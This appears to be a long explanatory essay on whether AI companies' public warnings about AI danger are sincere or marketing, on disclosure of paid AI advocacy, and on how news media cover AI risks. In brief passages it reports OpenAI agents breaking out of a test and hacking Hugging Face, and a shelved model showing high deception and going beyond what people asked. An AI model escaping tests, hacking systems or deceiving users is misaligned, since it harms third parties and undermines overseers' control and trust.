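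A creator paid to say that America should lead in AI, or that governments should ban superintelligence, isn't obviously selling anything, so disclosure rules for product endorsements may not apply. When the Federal Election Commission updated its rules for online political advertisements in 2023, it didn't require influencers to disclose payments from campaigns. Viewers may therefore have a clearer right to know who paid for a chatbot recommendation than who paid for an argument about human extinction.

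In practice, disclosure has varied widely. FLI requires all the creators it supports to disclose that support in a way that suits their platform. The two influencers in WIRED's report labelled their Build American AI posts as advertisements but did not name the group. Followers could see from the label that the posts were paid for, but not who had paid. This matters because sponsors with very different interests, such as a chip maker and a children's charity, might both pay for a post about AI. Most of the posts in the Urban Legend campaigns carried no label.

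Many readers miss the label even when a sponsored article has one. In *Going Native*, a 2016 study by Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans, 242 people read a news page containing an article that an advertiser had paid for. The label's wording and position varied, but only 17 participants (7%) recognised the article as advertising. Labels in the middle of the article worked better than those at the top, which readers tended to skip. People who recognised the advertisement thought less of it, which gives sponsors a reason to prefer less noticeable labels.

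Disclosure can also lead the speaker to exaggerate more. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar they saw only briefly. Advisers who had a better look sent them suggestions, and some advisers earned more when the guesses were too high. These advisers suggested about $20 on average when their incentive was secret and about $24 when the guessers knew about it. Guessers discounted the advice more after the disclosure, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they did worse than guessers who had been told nothing.

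The researchers suggest that advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had given fair warning. If creators react the same way, a video that opens by thanking ControlAI or Google for its support could be more slanted than one with a hidden sponsor. A study could test this by comparing creators' scripts from before and after they learned they would have to name the sponsor.

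## Warnings issued by AI companies themselves

AI companies can spread a message without paying creators, because journalists report what their chief executives say. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic often warn about how dangerous AI could be, and many critics have concluded that these warnings are a form of advertising.

This marketing hypothesis has several versions, and in all of them the company would give the warning whether or not it believed it. A warning may convince investors and business customers that a product is powerful, or attract engineers who want to work on something historic. It may also persuade governments to adopt rules that large companies can afford to follow and new rivals can't, which economists call regulatory capture. Bristow and colleagues add that talk of distant extinction can distract from legal problems the companies already have, such as copyright and surveillance.

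### "Fear-based marketing" and "doom trolling"

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could fix their own systems first. Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, and so had his own motive to criticise it, called the announcement "fear-based marketing". Four months later OpenAI gave a similar warning about one of its own models.

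Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, made the fullest case against such warnings in a June 2026 New York Times essay, *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*. Anthropic had just published "When AI Builds Itself", a report on the possibility that AI would design its own successors and people would lose control of it. Newport calls this kind of publicity "doom trolling" and compares it to an imagined announcement by Ford that its trucks might soon burst into flames, but that it could do nothing about it because the technology was too important to slow down.

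Newport argues that a company that keeps building AI while warning that it could wreck the economy or wipe out humanity is behaving monstrously, whether or not it believes the warning. If it does, it should stop building at once and lobby to make its rivals stop too. If it doesn't, it is frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. Newport wants the companies to sell AI like any other product, by explaining its benefits and taking responsibility for its harms. He would also make the government's voluntary safety tests compulsory, which would test the claims of any company that boasted about how destructive its models were.

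The Ford comparison is unfair in one way, because carmakers do warn the public about dangerous faults. But they also recall and repair the vehicles, whereas Anthropic's report described a danger without offering a fix.

Newport is less sure about the companies' motives than his two options suggest. In an interview for PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026), he listed investment, recruitment and regulatory capture as motives, but said Silicon Valley culture explained the warnings more than any of these did. People there have discussed machines replacing humanity for so long that the idea seems normal to them, and he doubted that the warnings were "some grand game of 4D chess". If he is right, many of the people giving the warnings probably believe them.

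### If one company stopped

Companies usually answer Newport's challenge to stop building by saying that others would carry on and a careful developer in the lead is better than a careless one. Newport replies that no principle of product safety lets a company sell something harmful because a competitor in another country might. He points to biotechnology companies in the 1990s, which lobbied for limits on genetic engineering instead of racing to clone humans before China did.

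An example with invented numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose three companies, one more careful than the others, are equally likely to build very powerful AI first. The chance of catastrophe is 4% if the careful company is first and 10% if either of the others is, so the overall risk is (4 + 10 + 10) ÷ 3 = 8%. If the careful company drops out, the risk rises to 10%.

But competition from the careful company might also make the others hurry. If that adds three percentage points to each figure, the risk with all three companies is 11%, and the careful company should have stopped. Stopping might also lead governments to halt the other two. If there were a one-in-four chance of that, and it removed the danger, the risk without the careful company would be 7.5%, which is lower than 8%.

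An AI company that believes its own warnings can have a good reason to keep developing AI only if it is much safer than its rivals and doesn't speed them up much. Nobody has measured either of these well, and a company that wants to continue would find it hard to estimate them fairly.

Even if Newport is right about what a worried company should do, he hasn't shown that a company that keeps building AI is only pretending to worry. People often keep doing profitable things they believe are dangerous. A reader of *Dear AI Companies*, Newport's blog post about the essay, cited fossil fuel companies in the 1970s, which knew the risks of their products and kept selling them. Another reader objected that those companies hid the danger, while AI companies advertise it. That is a real difference, but it also shows the drawback of asking AI companies to stop warning. If the danger is real and they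 won't stop building, the public is better off knowing about it.

### Amodei's reply and the duty to disclose

Dario Amodei answered this kind of criticism in a long post on X in August 2026. According to *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026), he denied that he or any other AI executive had turned the public against AI. He blamed a "crisis of trust" that began decades ago, in which people expect companies and governments to find new ways to cheat them. He argued that advertisements promising that AI will cure cancer would therefore fail, and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer". He thought the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet kept their promises to benefit the world. Until they did, he argued, being honest about the risks would be at least as good for their credibility as avoiding the subject.

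Amodei also rejected the charge of regulatory capture, saying that Anthropic had supported policies that slow down the leading companies and give smaller rivals an advantage. This is a better reply than a claim of sincerity because anyone can check whom a proposed rule burdens. In the same post he backed an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees US stockbrokers. A similar body for AI could end up favouring the companies that fund it.

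Some warnings are compulsory because US law requires companies that sell shares to the public to describe the main risks to their business, and investors can sue over serious omissions. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares in 2026, so alarming passages in their official filings reveal little about what their executives believe. But the law did not require Anthropic to publish "When AI Builds Itself". Newport notes that voluntary warnings could be used against a company in court, where it would struggle to argue that it hadn't known about the danger.

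### Who warns, and when they started

The table sets out what we would expect to see if the warnings were mainly marketing or mainly sincere.

| Question | Mainly marketing | Mainly sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies warn? | Those that need investors, staff or favourable rules | Those whose leaders already feared AI |
| When did the warnings start? | When there was something to sell or fund | Before then |
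| Do the companies accept losses? | Only if the publicity is worth more | Sometimes, even if it is worth less |
| Do outsiders confirm the claims? | Less often | More often |

Most heads of large technology companies have not warned about extinction. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fears of an AI takeover were valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018. Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared the technology to a microwave oven in 2023. If frightening people were a reliable way to sell AI, these companies would have had a reason to do it too.

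One answer is that they didn't need it, since they already had large profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic had to convince investors that losses today would lead to something enormous. But the founders' beliefs would also explain the pattern, because people who worried about AI set up both companies. Start-ups that need money but whose founders aren't worried could help distinguish the two explanations. Mechanize, whose founders attacked Yudkowsky and Soares's book, is one, and it plays down the danger. A single company can't settle the question, but a survey of what AI start-ups tell the public while raising money would be informative.

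The timing suggests that Altman's warnings were sincere, at least at first. In February 2015, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The essay can't have been an advertisement for ChatGPT, because it came almost a year before OpenAI was founded and long before the company had a product, although it may have helped Altman recruit staff and donors later that year. In 2023, when OpenAI had a successful product, he said that he didn't think we would all go extinct, which would be an odd time to soften the message if he was using fear to sell ChatGPT.

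### Costly signals

A company gives up little by issuing a warning, so its actions are better evidence of what it believes. A costly signal is an action, such as giving up income, that is worth the expense only to a sincere speaker.

Suppose a company warns that its new model is dangerous, and that delaying the release by two months would lose it $500 million in sales but bring it publicity worth $200 million. If the company thought the model was harmless, it would lose $300 million overall by delaying, so it would release the model. If it saw a 1% chance of a disaster costing it $50 billion, it would expect to save another $500 million by waiting and come out $200 million ahead, so it would delay. An outsider who sees the delay can therefore infer that the company believes its warning. But if the publicity were worth $600 million, the company would delay in either case, and the outsider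 couldn't tell from the delay whether it believed the warning.

Both companies in the example care only about profit, so a delay can show that a company believes a danger is real without showing that it cares about anyone else.

In 2023, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown, described four kinds of costly signal. A company can tie its hands with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, pay a sunk cost at the start, pay an instalment cost later, or pay a reducible cost, which it may earn back over time. Anthropic's offer of up to $100 million in credits to Project Glasswing members resembles a sunk cost but is partly reducible, because organisations that get used to the model may become paying customers.

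Anthropic probably lost more from an earlier decision to delay releasing Claude until another company had put out a similarly capable product, which meant giving up the chance to be first. We can't know how much that chance was worth, but ChatGPT has been far better known than Claude ever since.

An AI company commits itself to little by calling for everyone to pause. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic renewed its calls for a global pause. Newport read the company's report as saying only that a slowdown would be good if it were possible, and that Anthropic would keep going as long as less cautious developers did. A promise like that requires nothing of Anthropic until the others agree. Anthropic could make a stronger commitment by naming the conditions under which it would stop and letting outsiders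 judge whether they had been met.

### Was Mythos as dangerous as Anthropic claimed?

The Mythos announcement drew immediate suspicion, partly because most people couldn't test the model. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes one expert who thought it "smells overhyped" and suspected Anthropic of planting seeds "in the hype garden".

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, did have access to the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos finished the attack in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for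 the next best model. The network had no active defenders and the test didn't penalise the model for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended network.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviews the public evidence and treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills. It combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The sceptics who said the two models were about equal relied on tests of an early version of Mythos or on benchmarks that were too easy to separate them.

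The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Among 21 large organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had greatly increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, had already checked it with other AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

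Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's abilities "aren't just 'hype'". Two weeks later, Newport told PBS that Mythos was not a revolutionary jump in finding flaws or exploiting them. Epoch AI's review gives some support to his claim about finding flaws, but its evidence suggests he was wrong about exploiting them. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had made an alarmed video about Mythos, was more cautious in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, where he put the chance that people had overstated those capabilities at 50%.

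By holding Mythos back, Anthropic could delay the danger and give defenders time to prepare, but it couldn't prevent the danger. Mythos had a seven-month lead, so if progress had continued on trend, ordinary models would have caught up by about November 2026.

Anthropic released a version with safeguards to the public in June, two months after the announcement. Newport asks why the company couldn't have added the safeguards in April. If it could have, the delay looks more like publicity. But members of Project Glasswing used those two months to repair their software, which made a later release safer regardless of its safeguards.

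The warnings then cost Anthropic more than it had planned. On 12 June the US government banned foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, and the next day Anthropic suspended access for everyone. According to Chatham House, the government let Anthropic release one of the models to selected US companies and agencies on 26 June, and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. This seems to be an example of what CSET describes as a signal that is costly by accident. Anthropic lost all sales of its best models for nearly two weeks, which shows that frightening governments is a risky way to advertise. The loss is weaker evidence of sincerity than the delay in April, because Anthropic didn't choose it.

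### OpenAI's Astra models

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in its upcoming model Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. Seetharaman reported for Reuters that OpenAI had also paused much of its model development for two weeks after its agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic, which had been giving the louder warnings, insisted that month that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)).

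OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". It was the first model OpenAI had rated "critical" for hacking, meaning it could potentially break into well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. Customers therefore heard at almost the same moment that the model was historic and that it was dangerous. Delaying a launch like that by a few weeks could easily bring enough publicity to make up for the lost revenue.

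OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do. This decision is harder to explain as marketing, since OpenAI confirmed it only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it.

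The fault was also unflattering, which makes the admission more believable. A company that calls its model too good at hacking is praising it, but few customers want an assistant that deceives them. For that reason, OpenAI might have shelved the model even if it cared nothing about safety. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the lost sales may have been modest.

### The encryption warning

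On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They named no algorithms, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish their methods.

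Governments could check this announcement. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The marketing hypothesis would instead lead us to expect an announcement that nobody can check, about models that nobody else can use.

The companies also used less alarming language than the US National Security Agency, whose warning they could have repeated if they had wanted to spread fear. They said the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public". Three days earlier, the agency had called them "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

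Both companies also moved up the date for switching their own systems to newer encryption, from several years away to the first half of 2027. The expense suggests that they believe what they said, although the switch also protects them from attack.

Outside confirmation shows that a company's claim is true, but it does not show why the company made it, since a true claim about a powerful model can also be excellent advertising. Each warning needs its own evidence, because confirming that AI can find flaws in encryption does not confirm that it might escape human control.

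### Does fear sell?

The marketing hypothesis also assumes that the warnings work as marketing. Axios noted in March 2026 that Anthropic had just raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, while only 26% of US voters had a positive view of AI. Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in the second quarter. The warnings evidently didn't drive investors or customers away, but Anthropic's models were improving quickly, and that alone could explain the growth.

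Press coverage offers little sign that Anthropic has benefited from its emphasis on safety. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, an analysis of 12,000 articles from 2025 by the media monitoring company Carma, found that Anthropic's coverage was not substantially more positive than that of its main rivals. If Anthropic used fear mainly to get attention, it got little from the press. It accounted for 4% of coverage of AI companies, compared with 22% for OpenAI, and Amodei had 4% of the coverage of AI leaders, compared with Altman's 33%. The articles appeared before the Mythos announcement, and newspapers may not reflect the views of the engineers and businesses that Anthropic most wants to impress.

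If a company's warnings add to public distrust and reduce AI sales, the company bears only part of the loss. Suppose a warning costs the AI industry $1 billion in sales. A company with a tenth of the market would lose $100 million. If the same warning brought it $200 million from investors, it would come out ahead while its rivals lost $900 million. The rivals would have good reason to complain about fear-based marketing, even if the warning were true. The loss may also be small, since polls that Fortune (2026) cites found that people's use of AI kept rising even though more than three-quarters of Americans trusted it only rarely or sometimes.

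### When honesty and income conflict

Anthropic's stated strategy makes its safety and commercial motives especially hard to separate. If its leaders believe that a careful company should be among the leading AI developers, they need money to stay there, so a warning that attracts investors also serves their idea of safety. They could be sincere and still choose the warnings that raise the most money. The motives of an employee who resigns over safety are easier to judge because the employee gives up a salary.

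Warnings about jobs are a better test, because a company preparing to sell shares has reason to avoid a political backlash. Ma reports that as their companies prepared to go public, Amodei toned down his prediction about white-collar jobs and described AI as multiplying what workers produce, and Altman changed his message in a similar way.

Newport noticed the same change, but also thought the companies had replaced the warnings about jobs with warnings about AI improving itself beyond human control. Those warnings would be a strange way to reassure investors, and if the aim was to excite them, it is unclear why the companies dropped a prediction that had attracted so much attention. Amodei and Altman may have changed their minds about jobs, as Altman said he had. But the change came when it was financially convenient, so it deserves more scrutiny than one that would have cost them money.

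## What news coverage of AI contains

Several research teams have counted what the press publishes about AI. Positive coverage outnumbers negative coverage in most of the samples, and few articles mention human extinction, although the tone became much more negative in 2026. These counts mostly don't support the prediction that, if alarming stories attract the most attention, news organisations that depend on attention will be full of them.

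### Before ChatGPT

Older research found that coverage was friendly to the AI industry. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 published studies, most of which found a sharp rise in reporting on AI, with "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". In the UK in 2018, nearly 60% of articles about AI concerned the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

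Announcements take little work to cover because the company supplies the facts and quotations. A short-staffed newsroom may publish many of them, even if a frightening story would get more clicks.

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles about AI published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students read the articles and recorded whether each focused more on benefits or costs. Benefits dominated in 46% of articles and costs in 37%. The most common complaint, made in 53% of articles, was that AI didn't work well enough. Nine in ten articles focused on the present. Only five mentioned mass job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Hype was also rare, and articles more often described AI as falling short of earlier promises.

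The tone depended heavily on whom the journalist quoted.

| People quoted | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the AI product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

People with a stake include companies selling AI systems and university researchers describing their own. The table doesn't prove that quoting an outsider makes an article more critical, because an article that quotes only the developer may be about a product launch and would probably be upbeat anyway. Journalists can also criticize AI themselves. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38% of those in The New York Times were mainly negative, compared with 7% in The Wall Street Journal.

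The Journal was the most positive of the three newspapers overall, with benefits dominating in 58% of its articles, compared with 29% in The Washington Post. Many of its readers run or invest in businesses, so they may want to know what AI can do for them. But the Journal used no more hype than the others, and some of its articles criticized hype.

### After ChatGPT

Media attention to AI rose tenfold in the six months after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and articles associated AI more closely with danger, according to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024). The study analysed the language of 5,846 articles from the year around the launch. *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'* (Roe and Perkins) examined 671 British headlines from January to May 2023 and found that they alternated between describing great promise and warning of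 imminent danger.

João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied how The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil told the story of AI from June 2020 to September 2023, rather than scoring the tone of their coverage. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, all three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, and treated its arrival as unavoidable but its effects as uncertain. Magalhães rejects the claim that journalists have systematically hyped AI, but thinks they have served the interests of large technology companies by presenting it as inevitable. On this view, an article could avoid both doom and hype and still serve those companies' interests.

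The largest recent counts come from Carma, a media monitoring company. It examined 12,000 articles from 2025, drawn from 500 major outlets in 37 countries and territories, and classed 57% as positive. *Perceptions of AI*, by Carma's Jennifer Sanchis (2026), covers 6,006 articles from January to June 2026 and reports that the positive share had fallen to 47% and the negative share had risen from 13% to 28%. The remaining articles were factual or balanced. Sanchis doesn't explain how the company assigned these labels.

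The 2026 sample covers 45 countries and territories, so the different mix of countries may account for part of the change. Events probably account for more. Negative stories in 2026 dealt with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the use of AI in war, lawsuits, fake images and job losses. Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* reports that positive coverage in 2025 tended to follow model launches, conferences and investment announcements.

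Opportunities still made up 67% of mentions of opportunities and risks in 2026, down from 72% in 2025. Sanchis describes the coverage of risks as "moderate rather than alarmist". In 2021, journalists' complaints were mostly that AI didn't work well, but by 2026 they took for granted that it worked and asked who should control it.

### Who speaks

Chief executives made up 43% of the leading commentators in Carma's 2025 study. Academics made up 26% and regulators 20%, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Media optimism anchors global AI narrative despite gap in public trust*. In the first half of 2026, chief executives made up 30%, other senior executives 25%, regulators 22% and academics 14%.

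Coverage featuring chief executives was the most positive in both years. Most chief executives who talk about AI run companies that use it, and they talk about productivity, although the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic are well known for their warnings. The main exception to this positive coverage was layoffs, which came up in 11% of the 2026 coverage of chief executives and AI. About 52% of those articles were negative and 18% positive. Coverage featuring journalists as commentators was the most negative, but journalists made up only 2% of the commentators.

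Anthropic's share of the coverage of AI companies rose from 4% in 2025 to 17% in the first half of 2026. Sanchis attributes the rise to the company's clashes with the US government over military AI and export controls. The Mythos announcement came in the same period, so its warnings may have contributed, but a public fight with the government would have made news without them.

### Which dangers the press covers

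Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find the 16,312 articles that named one or more negative effects of AI and to sort those effects into types.

| Type of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
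| Societal, such as job losses and election deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual deepfakes | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risks came up in about 1,180 articles, or 2.8% of the sample. Since a passing mention was enough to count, articles whose main message was extinction were probably rarer still. The figure is rough, because 14.6% of the 1,060 model labels that the researchers checked by hand were plainly wrong.

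Doom content also includes warnings of mass unemployment, which are harder to count. About 25% of the 16,312 articles, or nearly 10% of the whole sample, mentioned economic risks, but that category also covers unstable financial markets and could include a story about one company replacing a few workers.

The researchers couldn't retrieve most articles behind paywalls, so their sample leans towards free websites, which usually depend on advertising. This makes it a better test of advertising-funded media than a sample of subscription newspapers, and extinction was still a minor subject. None of these studies directly tests the effect of revenue models, which would require comparing outlets by how they earn their money, including whether AI companies pay to use their articles.

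Outlets emphasise different dangers for different readers, according to *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which classified the risks in 12,385 articles from six countries. Social, economic and environmental risks appeared in 45% of the South African articles and 25% of the Israeli ones. In the US, right-wing outlets warned that the government might use AI to promote left-wing views, while left-wing outlets warned that AI might spread far-right conspiracy theories. On the safety of AI systems, right-wing outlets wrote more about catastrophe and left-wing outlets wrote more about weak safeguards.

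This resembles Mullainathan and Shleifer's prediction that competing publishers slant their coverage towards what their own readers believe. If that prediction is right, the most profitable fear to write about depends on the audience, and for many audiences it won't be extinction. But journalists who share their readers' politics might choose the same stories without any financial motive.

### AI compared with other news

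A third of articles about AI are negative, which is not a large share compared with the rest of the news. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) studied 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East from January 2022 to September 2024. They had GPT-4o and Google's Gemini label 8,924 articles about AI as negative, neutral or positive, along with 4,000 articles that came up in the same search but were mainly about something else.

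| Region | Negative articles about AI | Negative articles about other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| Other three regions | 12.8–14.7% | 14.9–24.5% |

North American outlets were less gloomy about AI than about other subjects, which is the opposite of what we would expect if fear of AI were unusually profitable. Their articles about AI were 15 percentage points more likely than articles published elsewhere to carry a cautionary lesson, but the gap shrank to 5 points once Piper and Pearman controlled for tone. Most of the extra caution was therefore associated with a general preference for bad news, which may well be commercial but isn't specific to AI.

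News coverage in other regions is not a neutral baseline either. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a study of Chinese state-aligned media that found plenty of national pride and optimism but almost no discussion of risk. A government that wants favorable coverage can influence it more than advertisers do.

Bárbara Mota used software to identify the topics and tone of 6,829 articles published from 2010 to 2024 in six newspapers from richer countries and six from poorer ones. According to Freie Universität Berlin's *Neue Publikation* (2026), the two groups told fundamentally different stories about AI, and poorer countries placed the greatest hopes in it, especially as a way to develop faster and depend less on foreign technology.

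### What a sentiment score measures

Software that scores an article's tone doesn't measure its accuracy. It would probably rate a factual report that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face as negative and an article saying that AI will cure every disease by 2030 as positive, although only the second is hype. If AI systems cause more incidents, accurate coverage will become more negative. The rise in negative articles in 2026 could therefore reflect sensationalism, worse events or both.

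Software that gives each article a single label also handles warnings badly when they double as praise. An article that describes Mythos as too good at hacking to release is flattering about the model's abilities and alarming about its effects, but it gets only one label.

Different methods can give very different measures of tone for the same period. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* reports automated scores for 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, of which 18.3% were positive, 5.1% negative and the rest neutral. Carma, by contrast, classed most articles from 2025 as positive. Both results could be right, because headlines contain fewer words than articles and the two projects drew on different outlets.

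Measuring doom and hype properly would require comparing each article's claims with the evidence available at the time of publication. This would be slow, but even a few hundred articles would show whether negative articles exaggerate more than positive ones.

### Social media, video and podcasts

Social media seems more negative about AI than the news. Medianet, an Australian media company, reviewed more than 50,000 news and social media items from January to August 2025. Comms Room's *Navigating AI's reputation risk* reports that 71% of print and online coverage emphasised AI's benefits, while 64% of social media posts were negative. The two percentages measure slightly different things, but the gap between news and social media is large.

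The most likely reason is that different people are speaking. Chief executives drove much of the positive news coverage, while people on Facebook, Reddit and X complained about job insecurity and poor chatbot service, and called for stricter regulation. Most of these complaints are about everyday life with AI, so a negative post is no more likely than a negative article to predict extinction.

Podcasts may be more favorable to AI. Sanchis found that AI had become a more popular subject on the 100 leading podcasts, and that chief executives used them to express positive views. The head of the recruitment company Adecco, for example, argued that talk of a "jobpocalypse" was oversold. On YouTube, the popular videos that Omeonga wa Kayembe studied dealt with advances in AI more often than with ethical and existential risks, though less popular ones may differ.

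### What people publish and what people see

All these studies count articles, posts or videos, but people don't see every item equally often. In a hypothetical example, a website publishes 100 stories about AI, five of them alarming. The 95 ordinary stories get 10,000 views each and the five alarming ones get 190,000 each, so each group gets 950,000 views. A study of the site's stories would find that 5% were alarming, but those stories would account for half of the views.

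In this example, the average alarming story gets 19 times as many views as the average other story, far more than wording could achieve. At Upworthy, one more negative word raised clicks by 2.3%. That gain would leave the alarming stories with about 5% of the views. Moving a political story from the bottom of a list to the top raised its chance of a click by at least 141%. An increase of 141% would give the alarming stories about 11% of the views.

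A viral post can get far more views than a typical news article. Matt Shumer's essay reportedly drew more than 80 million, while the 6,006 articles in Sanchis's sample would total about 60 million if each got 10,000. Yet a study of major news outlets would count the essay only once, if at all, through Fortune's republication. Such studies can therefore underestimate the reach of viral posts, whether they spread doom or hype.

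None of the news coverage studies above recorded how many people saw each article. Publishers have these figures for their own readers but rarely release them. TLDR (2026), which publishes newsletters for technology workers, says that eight of its 25 most-clicked stories early in the year were practical guides to AI coding tools. It also found that anxiety about careers drew more attention than product launches. TLDR was writing for potential advertisers, and its audience is unusually technical, so other readers may behave differently.

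In a better study, researchers would ask a representative sample of people to share records of what their phones and browsers showed them. The researchers would label everything about AI and could then compare what each person saw with what the press published in the same weeks.

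## How paying for attention affects forecasts

A journalist who wants a quote about the future of AI has little use for another commentator who agrees with the rest. Anyone who earns money from attention therefore has a reason to predict something different, even if they privately agree with everyone else.

### Why forecasters who agree make different predictions

Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, modelled a group of forecasters who have the same information and agree on how likely each outcome is. Those who turn out to be right share the publicity equally. If the publicity is worth P, an outcome has probability f, and n forecasters predict it, each of them can expect to earn:

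P × f ÷ n

Forecasters switch to whichever prediction pays more until every prediction pays the same. If there are N forecasters and an outcome has probability f, this happens when n = N × f forecasters predict that outcome, so an outcome with a 10% chance attracts 10% of the forecasters.

Suppose ten commentators compete for a prize that is split equally among those who predict correctly. They agree that over the next year AI progress has a 10% chance of stalling, an 80% chance of continuing at its present pace and a 10% chance of speeding up sharply. If all ten predict steady progress, each has an 80% chance of winning a tenth of the prize, so each one's expected share is 8%. A commentator who predicts a stall instead has only a 10% chance of being right but would win the whole prize, which raises the expected share to 10%.

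| Predict a stall | Predict steady progress | Predict a speed-up | Expected share for each steady forecaster | Expected share for a lone dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 8% | 10% |
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 8.9% | 10% |
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 10% | 10% |

Once the split is one, eight and one, nobody gains by switching. A second commentator who predicted a stall would have to share the prize and could expect only 5% of it.

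The public now hears three different forecasts from ten people who agree. The average of the ten is still right because the two extreme forecasts cancel out, but someone who follows only one of the extreme forecasters is misled.

An employer that relies on the forecasts can prevent extreme ones. Suppose the prize is worth $100,000, and an extreme forecast reduces the forecaster's pay by $3,000 because it leads the employer to make worse plans. A dissenter then expects to earn $7,000, less than the $8,000 from agreeing with everyone, so all ten forecasters predict steady progress. Most people who make videos or write newsletters about AI have no employer that plans around their forecasts.

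In the model, a forecaster has to be right to win the prize. Laster and colleagues also discuss the "Rolodex hypothesis", in which forecasters gain publicity from an extreme view whether or not it comes true, because journalists know whom to call for it. If a conference booked one speaker for each of the three outcomes and paid them all the same, the ten commentators would divide about three, four and three. Six of them would then be predicting the two less likely outcomes, which have a combined chance of 20%. This version suits long-range forecasts about AI better, because speakers are paid decades before anyone knows who was right.

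### Twenty years of economic forecasts

Laster and colleagues tested their model on 1,197 forecasts of the next year's US economic growth, published in the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* from 1976 to 1995. The newsletter holds an annual dinner for the most accurate forecaster. The business press also writes about winners and tends to ignore the worst performers, which makes it less risky to publish a forecast far from everyone else's.

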